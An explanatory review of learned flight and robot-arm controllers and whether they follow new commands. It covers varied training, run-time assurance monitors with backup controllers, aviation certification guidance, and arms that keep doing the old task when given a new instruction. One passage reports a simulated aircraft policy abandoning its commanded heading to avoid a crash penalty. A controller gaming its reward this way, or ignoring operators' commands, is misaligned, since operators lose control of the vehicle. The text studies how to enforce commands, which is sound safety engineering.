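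One remedy is to start training episodes in unusual states. Hwangbo and colleagues started each episode with the simulated quadrotor at a random position, orientation, velocity and rotation, within limits. In many of these starts the drone was moving fast in the wrong direction, which a sudden new waypoint also produces. In 100 simulated recoveries from random states, the policy hit the ground 4% of the time, compared with 71% for a conventional controller that plans ahead with a simplified model of the aircraft. Some of these random states were impossible to recover from, such as falling upside down at full speed. The real drone also recovered after the researchers threw it into the air nearly upside down at about 5 metres per second. However, their waypoint test covered only a one-metre square, so it did not test high speed combined with a distant new waypoint.

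### Sequences of waypoints and random tracks

In *Evaluating reinforcement learning-based neural controllers for quadcopter navigation in windy conditions*, Andres, Martinez and colleagues (2025) tested more directly whether a policy needs to practise changes of command. They trained quadrotor policies in the AirSim simulator. In the basic version, every episode began at the same spot with one random waypoint up to 10 metres away and ended when the drone arrived, so the command never changed during an episode. In other versions, the drone had to reach two or three waypoints in a row.

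The test routes were a rhombus, a circle, a figure of eight and a zigzag, with four to seven waypoints each. A flight counted as a success only if the drone came within half a metre of every waypoint. The table shows averages over the four routes and includes results for two other changes the researchers tried in training.

| Training | Success without wind | Success in 10 m/s wind | Steps per flight in wind |
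|---|---|---|---|
| One waypoint | 100% | 82% | 130.7 |
| Two waypoints | 100% | 78% | 133.3 |
| Three waypoints | 100% | 89% | 132.3 |
| One waypoint, to within 0.1 m | 100% | 100% | 83.5 |
| One waypoint, in 10 m/s wind | 96% | 97% | 85.3 |

In still air, policies trained without any change of waypoint handled up to six in a row, as expected from the argument about memoryless policies. Training with several waypoints added little, whereas requiring more precision or adding wind helped a great deal. The differences between one, two and three waypoints are small enough to be due to chance, because each figure comes from only three training runs, taken at the point in training where average success was highest.

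This was an easy form of the problem because each new waypoint appeared only when the drone reached the previous one. The policy also set only target velocities, while the simulator's own flight controller kept the drone stable.

An earlier racing study, *Autonomous Drone Racing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Steinweg and colleagues, 2021), varied the targets more widely for a policy that controlled the rotors directly. The policy flew newly generated tracks throughout training, and it then completed 97.4% of 1,000 random tracks that it had never flown, crashing on the other 26. Random tracks alone were not enough. The policy had trained first on nearly straight tracks, with sharper turns as its crash rate fell, and had an extra reward for staying clear of gate frames. A policy trained with neither measure crashed on 71 tracks.

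Song and colleagues also tested how much of the track the policy needs to observe. On a fixed course, the policy flew almost as fast when it received the position of one upcoming gate (8.20 seconds per lap) as when it received two (8.14 seconds). When they displaced the gates at random, in both training and tests, the policy that received one gate crashed in 23% of flights, compared with 2.5% for the policy that received two. They suggest that a policy can learn the layout of a fixed course. Varied training therefore works only if the observation contains the information the policy needs to respond. Training on displaced gates also made the policy 2.21% slower on the original course.

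All of this took place in simulation, and the gates stayed still during each flight, unlike in later work on moving tracks. Song and colleagues also flew a real drone at up to 60 km/h, but a conventional controller guided it along a path that the policy had produced beforehand, so the flight could not test how the policy responds to anything new.

### Following arbitrary paths

A path is a much more detailed command than a waypoint. In *DATT*, Huang, Spitzer and colleagues (2023) trained a quadrotor policy to follow any path on a horizontal plane, including some that no quadrotor can follow exactly, such as half a metre of straight flight followed by an instant change of direction. The policy receives ten points of the desired path, covering the next 0.6 seconds, and an estimate of forces such as wind. It was trained on smooth curves and zigzags between random points up to a metre from the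 centre in each direction.

On a real 40-gram quadrotor, the policy's average distance from the path was 4.9 centimetres for smooth curves and 8.3 for zigzags. A controller that planned ahead by simulating thousands of possible actions averaged 10.4 and 18.3. A conventional tracking controller crashed on all ten zigzags, although Huang and colleagues note that gentler settings might have prevented this while reducing accuracy on smooth paths. The policy also flew triangles and a five-pointed star, which it had not trained on but which resemble random zigzags.

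The form of the command mattered as much as its variety. In the main version, the policy received the path relative to the drone's own axes, so "ahead" meant ahead of the drone. When Huang and colleagues used the room's axes instead, training failed and the simulated drone strayed from the path, even though the paths were just as varied.

The preview of the path was also essential. Training failed again when the policy received only the next point, 0.02 seconds ahead. The average error in simulation was 24 centimetres with 0.3 seconds of preview and 5.5 centimetres with 0.6 seconds. The zigzags are therefore a weaker test of obedience than they first appear, because the policy receives each corner more than half a second before reaching it, while an operator's new command comes without warning. Such a command would make all ten points jump at once, which never happened on the unbroken paths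 used in training.

Huang and colleagues found that too much variety too early also did harm. They got the best results by training on a single path for the first 2.5 million steps and then switching to random ones. With random paths from the start, the error in simulation rose from 4.6 to 43.7 centimetres. All the paths were horizontal, so a command to climb a metre would be outside the policy's training distribution no matter how many paths it flew.

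### Outdoor flights with changing commands

Bøhn, Coates and colleagues ran the most realistic test here of changing commands, flying a learned controller on a 3.8-kilogram flying wing over two days at a Norwegian airfield (*Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Attitude Control of Fixed-Wing UAVs*, 2021). The controller moves the control surfaces to bring the aircraft to commanded roll and pitch angles. Their earlier simulation study, *Deep Reinforcement Learning Attitude Control of Fixed-Wing UAVs Using Proximal Policy Optimization* (2019), had shown that a policy could reach commanded angles and airspeeds from many starting states.

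The controller for the real aircraft was trained with commands that changed within each episode. Each episode lasted 18 seconds, and the simulator drew new target angles every 3 seconds, because a navigation system keeps updating its targets in flight. The reward was highest when both angles were within 3 degrees of their targets and the aircraft was rotating slowly. Training also used hindsight relabelling, and the controller needed only about three minutes of simulated flight to become airworthy.

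The argument about memoryless policies does not apply to this controller, because its inputs include the last ten measurements and a running total of past errors, which shrinks by 1% at each step. At 50 steps a second, half of the old total remains after 1.4 seconds, so the policy still receives traces of the old command after a new one arrives. Changing commands during training episodes gives the policy experience with these traces.

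In flight, the target angles came from a human pilot, an automated series of steps, and the guidance system of the ArduPlane autopilot as it followed a circle and then a rectangle of waypoints. The controller followed all three, although its training had not included a guidance system. On the second day the wind averaged about 12.5 metres per second, 70% of the aircraft's cruising speed. The order and timing of the commands were new, but their sizes were within the training range. ArduPlane commanded at most 55 degrees of roll, and training had gone up to 60.

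Obedience was also easier because ArduPlane converted each new waypoint into roll and pitch targets, so the learned controller only had to follow angles like those in training.

The controller's faults were mostly inaccuracies. The aircraft consistently settled a little off its target angle, which the guidance system corrected by shifting its commands. It rolled more slowly to the left than to the right because the simulator had exaggerated the twisting effect of the propeller. An early version of the controller oscillated so badly that the team had to halve its outputs to keep the aircraft in the air. Training with a longer delay between command and movement almost eliminated the oscillation. These faults came largely from differences between the simulator and the aircraft, so training on more varied commands would not have fixed them.

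### When the range of commands is too wide

If variety produces obedience, the obvious step is to train on every command an operator might give. *VVC-Gym* (Gong, Feng and colleagues, 2025) presents a simulated fixed-wing aircraft that shows how hard this can be. Each command sets a target speed, climb angle and heading. To succeed, the policy must bring all three close to their targets and keep them there for ten steps, all within 400 steps.

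In the normal version, commands include climb angles of up to 10 degrees and headings of up to 30 degrees either way. SAC, a standard algorithm, learned to carry out 90.4% of these commands. The hard version raises the limits to 85 and 170 degrees, which covers nearly every direction an aircraft could fly, and the results were very different.

| Training on the wide range | Commands carried out |
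|---|---|
| PPO | 0.04% |
| SAC | 1.08% |
| SAC with hindsight relabelling | 8.32% |
| PPO after imitating basic demonstrations | 38.31% |
| PPO after imitating the best demonstrations | 71.68% |

All of these policies received the command as an input and were trained on commands from the whole range. The policies mostly failed because they rarely achieved a difficult command by chance, and so had few successes to learn from. Relabelling helped, but demonstrations helped far more. The basic demonstrations came from a simple hand-designed controller that could carry out about a fifth of the commands. The best demonstrations came from repeatedly improving a policy and recording its successes, which eventually covered 78.55% of a grid of 50,715 commands. Most of the range was therefore physically achievable. A failure rate of 28% is still high for an aircraft in service.

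An operator can therefore learn little from a list of the training commands about which ones the policy can carry out, and has to measure success across the range of commands. In one demonstration, Gong and colleagues commanded a single policy to change heading, then accelerate, then climb. It completed all three, which is encouraging evidence that it can handle changes of command, but they do not report how often such sequences succeed.

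The reward can also undermine varied training. In one experiment, Gong and colleagues subtracted 1,000 points whenever the aircraft crashed or got into certain other bad states. For part of the training, the policy moved away from the commanded speed and direction until time ran out, because this lost fewer points than risking the penalty. It did so even though it received the command as an input and had trained on many different commands. The researchers' alternative was a smaller penalty, equal to the worst score the policy could have received in the remaining steps.

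## The view that commands must be enforced outside the policy

The best policy in Gong and colleagues' wide-range test carried out 72% of its commands, a rate too low for an abort command. Aerospace safety engineers conclude that ordinary software that people can check should have the authority to carry out commands, and that the policy should fly only within bounds set by that software.

On this view, the same safeguard should work regardless of why a policy ignores a command. The policy may have learned the wrong goal, or it may never have trained on the commanded combination of speed and waypoint.

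### Why good test results are not enough

Engineers normally check flight software by tracing each requirement, such as a maximum speed, to the lines of code that meet it. In PX4, a reviewer can find those lines and confirm that they work. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (July 2024) explains why this fails for a neural network. Training may produce thousands of weights used in basic arithmetic, and nobody can trace them to a requirement. A standard failure analysis also requires engineers to list in advance how a system could misbehave, which they may be unable to do for a network.

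Testing only partly makes up for this. If a policy obeys its commands in all of 1,000 independent test flights, its failure rate is below about 0.3% (3 divided by the number of flights) with 95% confidence. Showing a rate below one in a million would take about three million flights without a failure. A simulator can run that many, but the result then depends on how closely the simulator matches the aircraft. The result also holds only for the mix of situations and commands in the test. Retraining the policy changes its weights, so the old result no longer applies directly.

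Supporters of varied training can reply that software that can be checked may also fly badly. In Hwangbo and colleagues' simulated recoveries, the conventional controller hit the ground far more often than the learned policy. The engineers answer that they can work out where a simple controller is reliable and keep the aircraft within that region.

### A planner that holds the mission

In the first design, a conventional planner holds the mission and the policy only follows the planner's output. A new command takes this route:

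1. The operator sends the new waypoint, limit or abort to the planner.
2. The planner computes a path that carries out the command, starting from the aircraft's present position and velocity. For an abort, the path slows to a hover.
3. The planner passes the next short stretch of the path to the policy.
4. The policy outputs the thrust and body rates that should keep the aircraft on that stretch.
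5. The planner sends the next stretch, and the cycle repeats.

The policy never receives the mission, so it has no old destination to return to. In Bøhn and colleagues' flights, the ArduPlane autopilot had a role similar to the planner's. The design also makes testing easier, because short stretches of path vary much less than whole missions.

A planner still relies on the policy to follow the path. If the policy always stays within half a metre of its path, the planner can keep every path half a metre inside the permitted area. That margin has to cover the largest error, whereas Huang and colleagues' 8.3 centimetres for zigzags was an average. Training must also include the kinds of path that commands will produce. A policy trained only on fast flight may follow a stopping path badly, which would make the planner's abort fail too.

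Zahed, Tsai and colleagues (2026), in *Online Reinforcement Learning for Safe Gain Scheduling in Nonlinear Quadrotor Control*, give learning a smaller role. Their simulated quadrotor flies to a hover point along a five-second path computed from a fixed formula. A conventional controller follows the path by multiplying the errors in position, velocity, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) by numbers called gains. Larger gains correct errors more strongly. The policy only chooses one set of 14 gains from a finite list, and must keep each choice for a minimum time.

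The designers certify every set on the list beforehand. They use a number *V*, which grows with the tracking errors:

*V*(*z*) = *z*ᵀ*Pz*

Here *z* is the list of errors and *P* is a fixed matrix of weights. The designers choose a ceiling ρ low enough that the aircraft stays within its physical limits while *V* ≤ ρ. A set of gains qualifies only if *V* cannot rise past ρ while the controller uses that set. Because the same ceiling applies to every set, the aircraft should stay within its limits even if the policy chooses badly, as it may during training, when some of its choices are random.

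The policy's 15 inputs do not include the hover point. If an operator moved that point, the policy might choose unsuitable gains, but it could not steer the aircraft back to the old position. However, the proof requires the path to be smooth enough, with a bounded fourth derivative, and the errors to start below the ceiling. A planner that suddenly moved the path several metres could violate both conditions.

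Zahed and colleagues did not test a change of command. In the simulated flight they present, the policy chose large gains at first and smaller ones near the hover point, as intended. They did not compare it with a controller with fixed gains, so the benefit of the learned policy is unknown.

### How run-time assurance works

The second design lets the policy control the aircraft directly but checks each action first. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, describe several versions of this method, known as run-time assurance. In the simplest to picture, a monitor sits between the policy and the aircraft, with a trusted backup controller beside it. At every step, the monitor does the following:

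1. It predicts the state that the policy's proposed action would lead to.
2. From that state, it predicts the flight that would follow if the backup took over.
3. If the backup would keep every limit, the monitor lets the policy's action through.
4. Otherwise, it sends the backup's action to the aircraft instead.

In symbols, let *S*_h be the set of states from which the backup can keep every limit. The aircraft then receives

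*u* = *u*_policy if the predicted next state is in *S*_h, and *u*_backup otherwise.

An aircraft that starts in *S*_h should never leave it. The monitor allows only policy actions that lead to another state in *S*_h, and the backup can by definition stay within the limits from any state in the set. This holds for any policy, provided that the predictions are accurate and run until the backup reaches a state it can hold, such as a hover.

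One of Hamilton and colleagues' test tasks was to balance a pendulum within 1 radian of upright. Their monitor predicted the backup's behaviour for up to 100 steps, or five seconds. Simulating the backup at every step takes computing time, so some monitors use a formula for *S*_h that engineers derived in advance. The formula is faster but can be hard to derive without making it too conservative.

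### When the backup must take over

A drone flying straight at the edge of a closed zone shows why the monitor has to look ahead. Suppose the drone flies at 20 m/s, and the backup can brake at 10 m/s². The braking distance is

*v*² / 2*a* = 20² / (2 × 10) = 20 m

If the backup takes 0.1 seconds to start braking, the drone travels another 2 metres first. The monitor must therefore switch to the backup at least 22 metres before the boundary. If it switched only when the drone crossed the boundary, the drone would stop 22 metres inside the closed zone.

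| Speed | Distance during the delay | Braking distance | Latest switch before the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 1 m | 5 m | 6 m |
| 20 m/s | 2 m | 20 m | 22 m |
| 30 m/s | 3 m | 45 m | 48 m |

The monitor also has to allow for the time between checks. At 50 checks a second, the drone moves 0.4 metres between checks. If it is 22.3 metres away now, it will be 21.9 metres away at the next check, so the monitor has to switch immediately.

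The guarantee holds only if these numbers are right. If the drone can brake at only 8 m/s², it needs 25 metres to stop, plus the 2 for the delay, and ends up 5 metres past the boundary. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air. If it turned away with a sideways acceleration of 10 m/s², it would travel *v*²/*a* = 40 metres toward the boundary before flying parallel to it, even if the turn started instantly.

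A new limit can also arrive too late. If an operator closes a zone 15 metres ahead of the drone, the drone has 13 metres left to brake after the delay and crosses the boundary at almost 12 m/s. No monitor can prevent this, but the software that accepts the command could at least warn the operator that the aircraft cannot comply in time.

### What a backup cannot do, and what it costs

A monitor enforces limits, but a drone can fly to the wrong place without breaking any. If the operator moves a waypoint and the policy continues to the old gate through permitted airspace, the monitor will not intervene. When it does intervene, a backup that can only brake and hover keeps the drone safe but cannot take it to the new waypoint. Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer (2020) acknowledge in *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning* that recovery controllers are very likely to disrupt the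 aircraft's task.

Engineers can answer this objection by combining a planner for waypoints with a monitor for limits. They could also turn the new waypoint into a limit by drawing a corridor that leads to it. If the policy left the corridor, a conventional autopilot would take over and fly the rest of the way. The aircraft would still carry out the new mission, though probably more slowly. An abort command could switch to the same autopilot without waiting for the policy to approach a limit.

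The FAA roadmap asks why engineers would not make a backup this capable the primary system. The usual answer is that a policy may fly much faster or more efficiently than the backup, so engineers want to use the policy whenever they safely can.

Handing control back to the policy creates another difficulty. Suppose the backup has stopped the drone at a new boundary and the policy's next gate lies on the other side. If the policy regains control, it accelerates toward the gate and the backup has to brake again. This could repeat until the battery ran out. To prevent this, the backup would have to stay in control until the route changed, or the policy would need the boundary as one of its inputs.

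Cautious assumptions about braking also make the drone slower. If a safety net is 15 metres beyond a gate, a monitor designed for 10 m/s² of braking and a 0.1-second delay must limit the drone to about 16.3 m/s at the gate. If the drone can actually brake at 20 m/s², 22.6 m/s would have been safe. An engineer who assumes the lower braking figure, perhaps because nobody has measured braking in strong wind, makes the speed limit more than a quarter lower than it needs to be.

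If a policy and its monitor are poorly matched, the monitor can override the policy most of the time. In one pendulum simulation in *Learning When to Act* (2026), the monitor did so on 80.6% of steps when the policy could no longer choose the time between control updates.

Some monitors reduce the disruption by correcting the policy's actions instead of replacing the policy. At each step, they find the action closest to the policy's that stays within every limit. A drone flying diagonally toward a boundary could then slow its motion toward the boundary while keeping its motion along it. Lazarus and colleagues instead used reinforcement learning to decide when to switch to a recovery controller. This can balance safety against disruption, but the decision to switch is then learned, and the recovery controller, though verified, cannot help if the switch comes too late.

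### Training beside a monitor

A monitor can also protect the aircraft during training, when the policy tries many bad actions, but the policy may come to rely on it. To measure this reliance, Hamilton and colleagues trained 880 policies on the pendulum and on simulated spacecraft docking in two or three dimensions. None of the tasks involved an aircraft. They tested the policies with the monitor on and again with it off, expecting that a policy that relied on the monitor would do much worse without it.

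The table gives results for policies trained with PPO alongside a monitor that simulated the backup's flight. In half the cases, the policy lost reward whenever the monitor intervened.

| Task | Penalty for interventions | Success, monitor on | Success, monitor off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Docking in 2D | No | 92% | 34% |
| Docking in 2D | Yes | 73% | 46% |
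| Docking in 3D | No | 50% | 44% |
| Docking in 3D | Yes | 89% | 92% |

The training data plausibly explains the large drop in 2D docking. Without a penalty, the algorithm recorded the policy's proposed action with the result of the backup's action. If the policy proposed flying too fast and the backup slowed the spacecraft, the record paired a reckless action with a good result, so training did little to teach the policy to slow down by itself.

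Among ten policies trained with the same settings but different random seeds, some came to depend on the monitor and others did not. The penalty made dependence less likely but did not rule it out. In the docking tasks, the penalty was only 0.001 points per step, compared with 1 point for docking, and Hamilton and colleagues left the effect of a larger one to later work.

Training without a monitor, but with a penalty for breaking limits, gave the most consistently good policies. This penalty was at least 0.1 points per step in the docking tasks, a hundred times the penalty for an intervention, which may explain part of the difference. Where training itself has to be safe, Hamilton and colleagues recommend penalising interventions. They also found that the monitor that worked best used a precomputed safe set and switched fully to the backup at the last moment. They think intervening late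 lets the policy explore more.

One reply to the worry about reliance is to leave the monitor on and treat it and the policy as a single system. *Learning When to Act* gives some support for this in a simulated quadrotor. When the researchers removed the monitor and its penalty, one measure of deviation from the target state rose from 2.33 to 6.99. The average time between control updates, which the controller is designed to lengthen, fell from 0.281 to 0.222 seconds. The monitor therefore seemed to improve performance as well as safety. But an aircraft built this way has less protection if a sensor fault disables the monitor, so engineers should know how the policy flies without it.

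### Learned controllers and monitors on the X-62A

The US military has tested learned controllers and safety monitors on the X-62A, or VISTA, a modified F-16 fighter. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes flights for Air Combat Evolution, a programme of the defence research agency DARPA. It also describes a team that trained a newer kind of neural network and had it flying the aircraft live within six months. The teams preparing for flight worked with a fixed task and fixed sets of observations and actions. The flights show that learned controllers can fly a fighter, but are weak evidence about how one would respond to a command outside its task.

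In September 2024 flight tests described in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026), a human pilot flew the X-62A while the monitor, called Guardrails, blended the pilot's commands with those of a backup controller to keep the aircraft within its limits. It succeeded at all 14 test points, including some where the pilot deliberately tried to break the limits. A pilot trying to break the limits is a useful stand-in for a policy that fails to follow instructions, because the monitor has to handle unsafe commands in both cases. But a policy could produce rapid or strange sequences of commands that no pilot would try.

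*Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) combined a monitor with a learned controller, but only in simulation. The controller had learned through reinforcement learning to hold a given altitude, heading and speed. The monitor changed the controller's commands when necessary to avoid a collision or keep the aircraft out of a closed area. The engineers designed the monitor with a simple aircraft model, then tested it on a more detailed model of the X-62A based on flight data. This is a fairly direct test of enforcing a limit on a learned controller, though errors in the detailed model could hide problems that a real flight would reveal.

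### What aviation guidance covers

Aviation authorities have not yet decided how to approve learned components, and most of their guidance does not cover reinforcement learning. The FAA roadmap distinguishes "learned AI", which stays fixed in service, from "learning AI", which keeps changing. A policy that stops training before flight is learned AI, and each new version would need its own safety assurance. The FAA wants to begin with uses where a failure would do little harm.

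The European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA (2026), is working on two documents. The first is a proposed set of specifications, NPA 2025-07, which it published in November 2025. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the proposal covers supervised learning (from labelled examples) and unsupervised learning (finding patterns in unlabelled data), with reinforcement learning to follow. The second is a concept paper. EASA extended its latest draft to cover reinforcement learning and operations with no human user present.

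The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are writing a joint standard, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). Its first issue covers only supervised learning that stops before the system enters service. It also excludes any function above level C, the middle of five levels that rank software by the harm its failure could cause. A controller whose failure could be catastrophic would therefore be excluded even if it had learned from labelled examples.

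| Document | Status | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| FAA roadmap, July 2024 | A plan for developing guidance | No specific provisions |
| EASA NPA 2025-07, November 2025 | Proposal; comments closed in March 2026 | Left for later |
| EASA concept paper, June 2026 | Draft; consultation ended in August 2026 | Included |
| ARP6983 / ED-324, first issue | Draft, due 31 December 2026 | Left for the second issue |

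In September 2026, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that EASA had not yet responded to the comments on its proposal. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. EUROCAE's *WG-114* lists a separate study, due in June 2027, of what the joint standard lacks for reinforcement learning.

Run-time assurance could get around some of these gaps. If a conventional monitor and backup keep the aircraft safe whatever the policy does, engineers can argue that the policy needs less scrutiny. The FAA has not accepted this argument in general. In its roadmap, it lists run-time assurance as a research topic and questions whether the monitor's model is designed correctly and how much confidence the backup deserves. In its guidance, EASA also expects a workable way for people to override a system and recover from its errors, and warns that simply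 putting a human "in the loop" is not enough.

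## When training gives a policy a reason to use its command input

A monitor can stop a drone at a boundary, but some controller still has to fly it to a new waypoint. If that controller is the policy, the policy needs an input for the command. The effect of that input depends on whether, during training, its value stayed constant, changed in step with the rest of the observation, or changed independently of it.

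### A command that never changed in training

Suppose a designer gives a policy an input for a speed setting, meaning to use it later, and leaves it at the same value in every training episode. One might expect the trained policy to ignore it. A single unit of a neural network is enough to show why it may not:

*u* = *w*·*s* + *v*·*g* + *b*

Here *s* is a number from the observation, *g* is the command, *w* and *v* are weights, and *b* is the bias, a constant that the unit always adds. Gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts *w*, *v* and *b* in small steps that reduce the training error. If δ is the rate at which the error grows with *u*, and η is the learning rate, then each step makes these changes:

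change in *b* = −η·δ

change in *v* = −η·δ·*g*

If *g* is fixed at *c*, each step changes *v* by *c* times the change in *b*, so the total change in *v* is *c* times the total change in *b*.

Suppose *c* = 1 and *v* starts at 0.1. If *b* rises by 0.4 during training because a larger constant term lowers the loss, gradient descent also raises *v* by 0.4, to 0.5. An operator who later sets *g* to 3 shifts the unit's output by 0.5 × (3 − 1) = 1.0. Training provided no information about the correct shift, which might have been −1.0 or zero.

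*Learning to Reason with Neural Networks* (2022) gives the training equations for a linear model with one input held at 1. The weight on that input and the bias receive identical updates, so training determines only their sum. *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (2023) proves the corresponding result for a network with two layers of weights.

The constant that the designer happens to choose also matters. In each row below, *v* starts at 0.1 and *b* rises by 0.4.

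| Value of *g* throughout training | Final *v* | Shift in output when *g* becomes 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | +0.3 |
| 1 | 0.5 | +1.0 |
| −1 | −0.3 | −1.2 |

In the first row, the weight stays at its random initial value. *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks* (2017) describes this effect more generally. If every training example is zero along some direction of the input space, training never changes the weights along that direction.

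A real policy has hundreds of units, whose shifts may cancel or add up. Many training programs also rescale the weight updates or penalise large weights, so the exact numbers would differ. Still, an untrained input can act as a disturbance. If an experimenter changed only this command, the policy's actions would change, and the experimenter could conclude that the policy was following the command unless they checked the flight. A designer who wants a reserved input to do nothing can set its weights to 0 before training and hold the input at 0 throughout, so that gradient descent leaves those weights at 0.

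### A command that the scene gives away

Even if the command changes during training, a policy does not need to use it when the surroundings always predict it. If a survey drone gets the command "left" at every water tower and "right" at every bridge, its policy can fly every training episode perfectly by reading the command, or by recognising the landmark and ignoring the command.

Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, describe this situation with a bound from information theory. The entropy *H* is the average uncertainty about something, measured here in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The mutual information *I*(command; action | scene) is how much an onlooker who already knows the scene learns about the command by watching the action. It equals the uncertainty before watching minus the uncertainty afterwards:

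*I*(command; action | scene) = *H*(command | scene) − *H*(command | action, scene)

The last term cannot be negative, so

*I*(command; action | scene) ≤ *H*(command | scene).

The bound means that the actions can depend on the command only to the extent that the scene doesn't predict it. At the water tower the command is always "left", so the bound is zero. If "left" and "right" were equally common there, the bound would be one bit. If "left" came up 99% of the time, it would be only 0.08 bits, so a few exceptions raise the bound very little.

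Lian and colleagues conclude that a bound of zero prevents a model from learning to depend on the command, which is slightly too strong. Training cannot distinguish a policy that reads the command from one that recognises the landmark, just as it cannot distinguish a goal from its proxy, so it may produce either policy. A bound above zero also does not guarantee obedience. If a coin toss sets the speed limit at 20 or 30 m/s, there is one bit of uncertainty about the command, but a drone that never exceeds 15 m/s satisfies both limits with the same flight.

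There are two reasons to expect models that read written instructions to rely on the landmark. *APT* (2026) points out that one instruction covers a whole recorded movement. A 200-step recording therefore gives the model 200 image-action pairs but only one sentence, so the images are far more varied than the language. The images also take up more of the input. According to *When Vision Overrides Language*, an instruction typically takes up dozens of the units the model processes, while the images take up hundreds or thousands.

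### Robot arms with a changed instruction

The best measurements again come from robot arms that learned mainly by imitating demonstrations.

Lian and colleagues trained the same kind of model with and without written instructions. They tested it on RoboCasa, a collection of simulated household tasks, and on the four task sets of LIBERO, a widely used simulated benchmark.

| Test | Success with instructions | Success without instructions |
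|---|---|---|
| RoboCasa | 47.8% | 44.6% |
| LIBERO Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| LIBERO Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| LIBERO Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| LIBERO Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |

In the first three LIBERO sets, each scene has only one task, and a model that never received instructions did almost as well as one that received them. In LIBERO Goal, the same scene has several tasks, such as putting a bowl in a drawer or on a stove. Without instructions, the success rate fell to about what guessing among the set's ten tasks would achieve. With instructions, it stayed as high as in the other sets, so a model of this kind can learn to use its command input when the scene alone does not identify the task.

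These figures measure how much the scenes reveal, but not whether a normally trained model uses its instructions. *When Vision Overrides Language* tested that by deleting the instructions from models that had trained with them. On LIBERO Object, success fell from 98.4% to 98.2% for OpenVLA-OFT, from 98.2% to 56.6% for π0.5, and from 98.8% to 26.8% for π0, an older version of π0.5.

π0 needed an instruction to work well, but the content of the instruction hardly affected which object it picked up. When asked for a different object in the same scenes, it completed none of the new tasks and did the old one in 45.0% of trials.

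That result comes from LIBERO-CF, a benchmark the researchers built by assigning 50 new, feasible tasks to the old LIBERO scenes. The table gives averages over the benchmark's four sets.

| Model | Completed the new task | Did the old task instead |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 13.2% | 60.9% |
| X-VLA | 13.8% | 39.3% |

Some of these failures reflect a lack of skill, since part of the benchmark uses objects that the models had never handled in the training scenes. To separate this from the effect of the old target, the researchers removed that target from one set of scenes and gave the same new instructions. Average success for the first three models rose from 20% to 40%. The old target had therefore kept the arms from completing some tasks they could do, but most attempts failed even without it.

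In a cleaner comparison, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (*Encoded but Not in Control*, 2026) asked for a different object in the LIBERO Object scenes, using only objects that had appeared in training and that the arm could reach. Four recent models still headed for the original object in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials. On physical arms, the two models tested did so in 80.8% and 94.2% of trials.

The new instructions did reach the networks. Jiang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of two of the models, and it identified the requested object almost perfectly. Because the instruction contains the object's name, this shows only that the networks retained the name. Instructions could also disturb the arm without directing it. When the researchers replaced the whole instruction with an unrelated sentence, π0.5's success at the original task fell from 98.2% to 64.9%. The constant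 speed setting might likewise have an effect other than the one an operator wants.

### Two attempts to strengthen the instruction

Lian and colleagues' remedy is to train a model that makes one prediction from the images alone and another from the images and the instruction together. An added term in the training objective rewards internal representations of the action when they make the instruction easier to guess than it would be from the images alone. The term gives no reward for an action that would suit every instruction.

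Success rose from 47.8% to 52.6% on RoboCasa and from 97.4% to 99.4% on LIBERO Goal. On SimplerEnv, a simulated benchmark that looks quite different from the training data, it rose from 55.2% to 66.5%. A physical arm that had to pick out one of four vegetables succeeded in 97 of 120 trials, up from 71. These figures measure ordinary task success, which also improves if the arm just gets better at grasping.

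*When Vision Overrides Language* leaves the trained model alone and changes how the arm uses it. In counterfactual action guidance, the software computes one action with the instruction and one without it, then exaggerates the difference:

*a* = *a*_without + ω·(*a*_with − *a*_without)

Suppose the arm would move 10 cm to the left without an instruction, and the command to take an object on the right reduces this to 6 cm. The instruction has shifted the movement 4 cm to the right. With ω = 1.5, the value the researchers used for π0.5, the software increases this shift to 6 cm, so the arm still moves 4 cm to the left. With ω = 3, it would move 2 cm to the right. If the instruction made no difference to the action, raising ω would have no effect. Higher values also magnify errors, and the researchers found that too much guidance made the arm less accurate.

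Guidance raised π0.5's success on new tasks from 13.2% to 16.8%, and using a second model, trained without instructions, to supply *a*_without raised it to 21.7%. The arm did the old task 60.9% of the time without guidance, 43.5% with it, and 36.2% with the second model. Guidance was therefore better at stopping the wrong behaviour than at producing the right one. It also increased the time to compute each batch of actions from 80 to about 130 milliseconds. That is tolerable for an arm that computes 15 steps at once, but a racing policy that acts 50 times a second has only 20 milliseconds per action.

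A few extra demonstrations improved results more than either method. The researchers trained π0.5 on a physical arm with 20 demonstrations of each familiar task and zero, one or two of each new task in the same scene. In 40 trials, ten on each of four new tasks, it succeeded 3 times with no demonstrations of the new task, 8 times with one and 22 times with two. Adding guidance to the two demonstrations raised this to 30. The samples are small, but supporters of varied training would predict this increase. Lian and colleagues likewise call collecting ambiguous scenes the fundamental solution, and they offer their own method partly because so much existing data lacks such scenes.

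Hiding the instruction at random during training, an easier way to add variety, reduced success on one set of new tasks from 24.4% to 3.7%, even with guidance. Training a model to produce the usual action when the instruction is hidden rewards it for acting without the instruction.

### From demonstrations to rewards

The failure rates of these arms are weak evidence about a flight policy that receives a few dozen numbers and learned from reward. The comparison between policies that use the command and those that ignore it does carry over.

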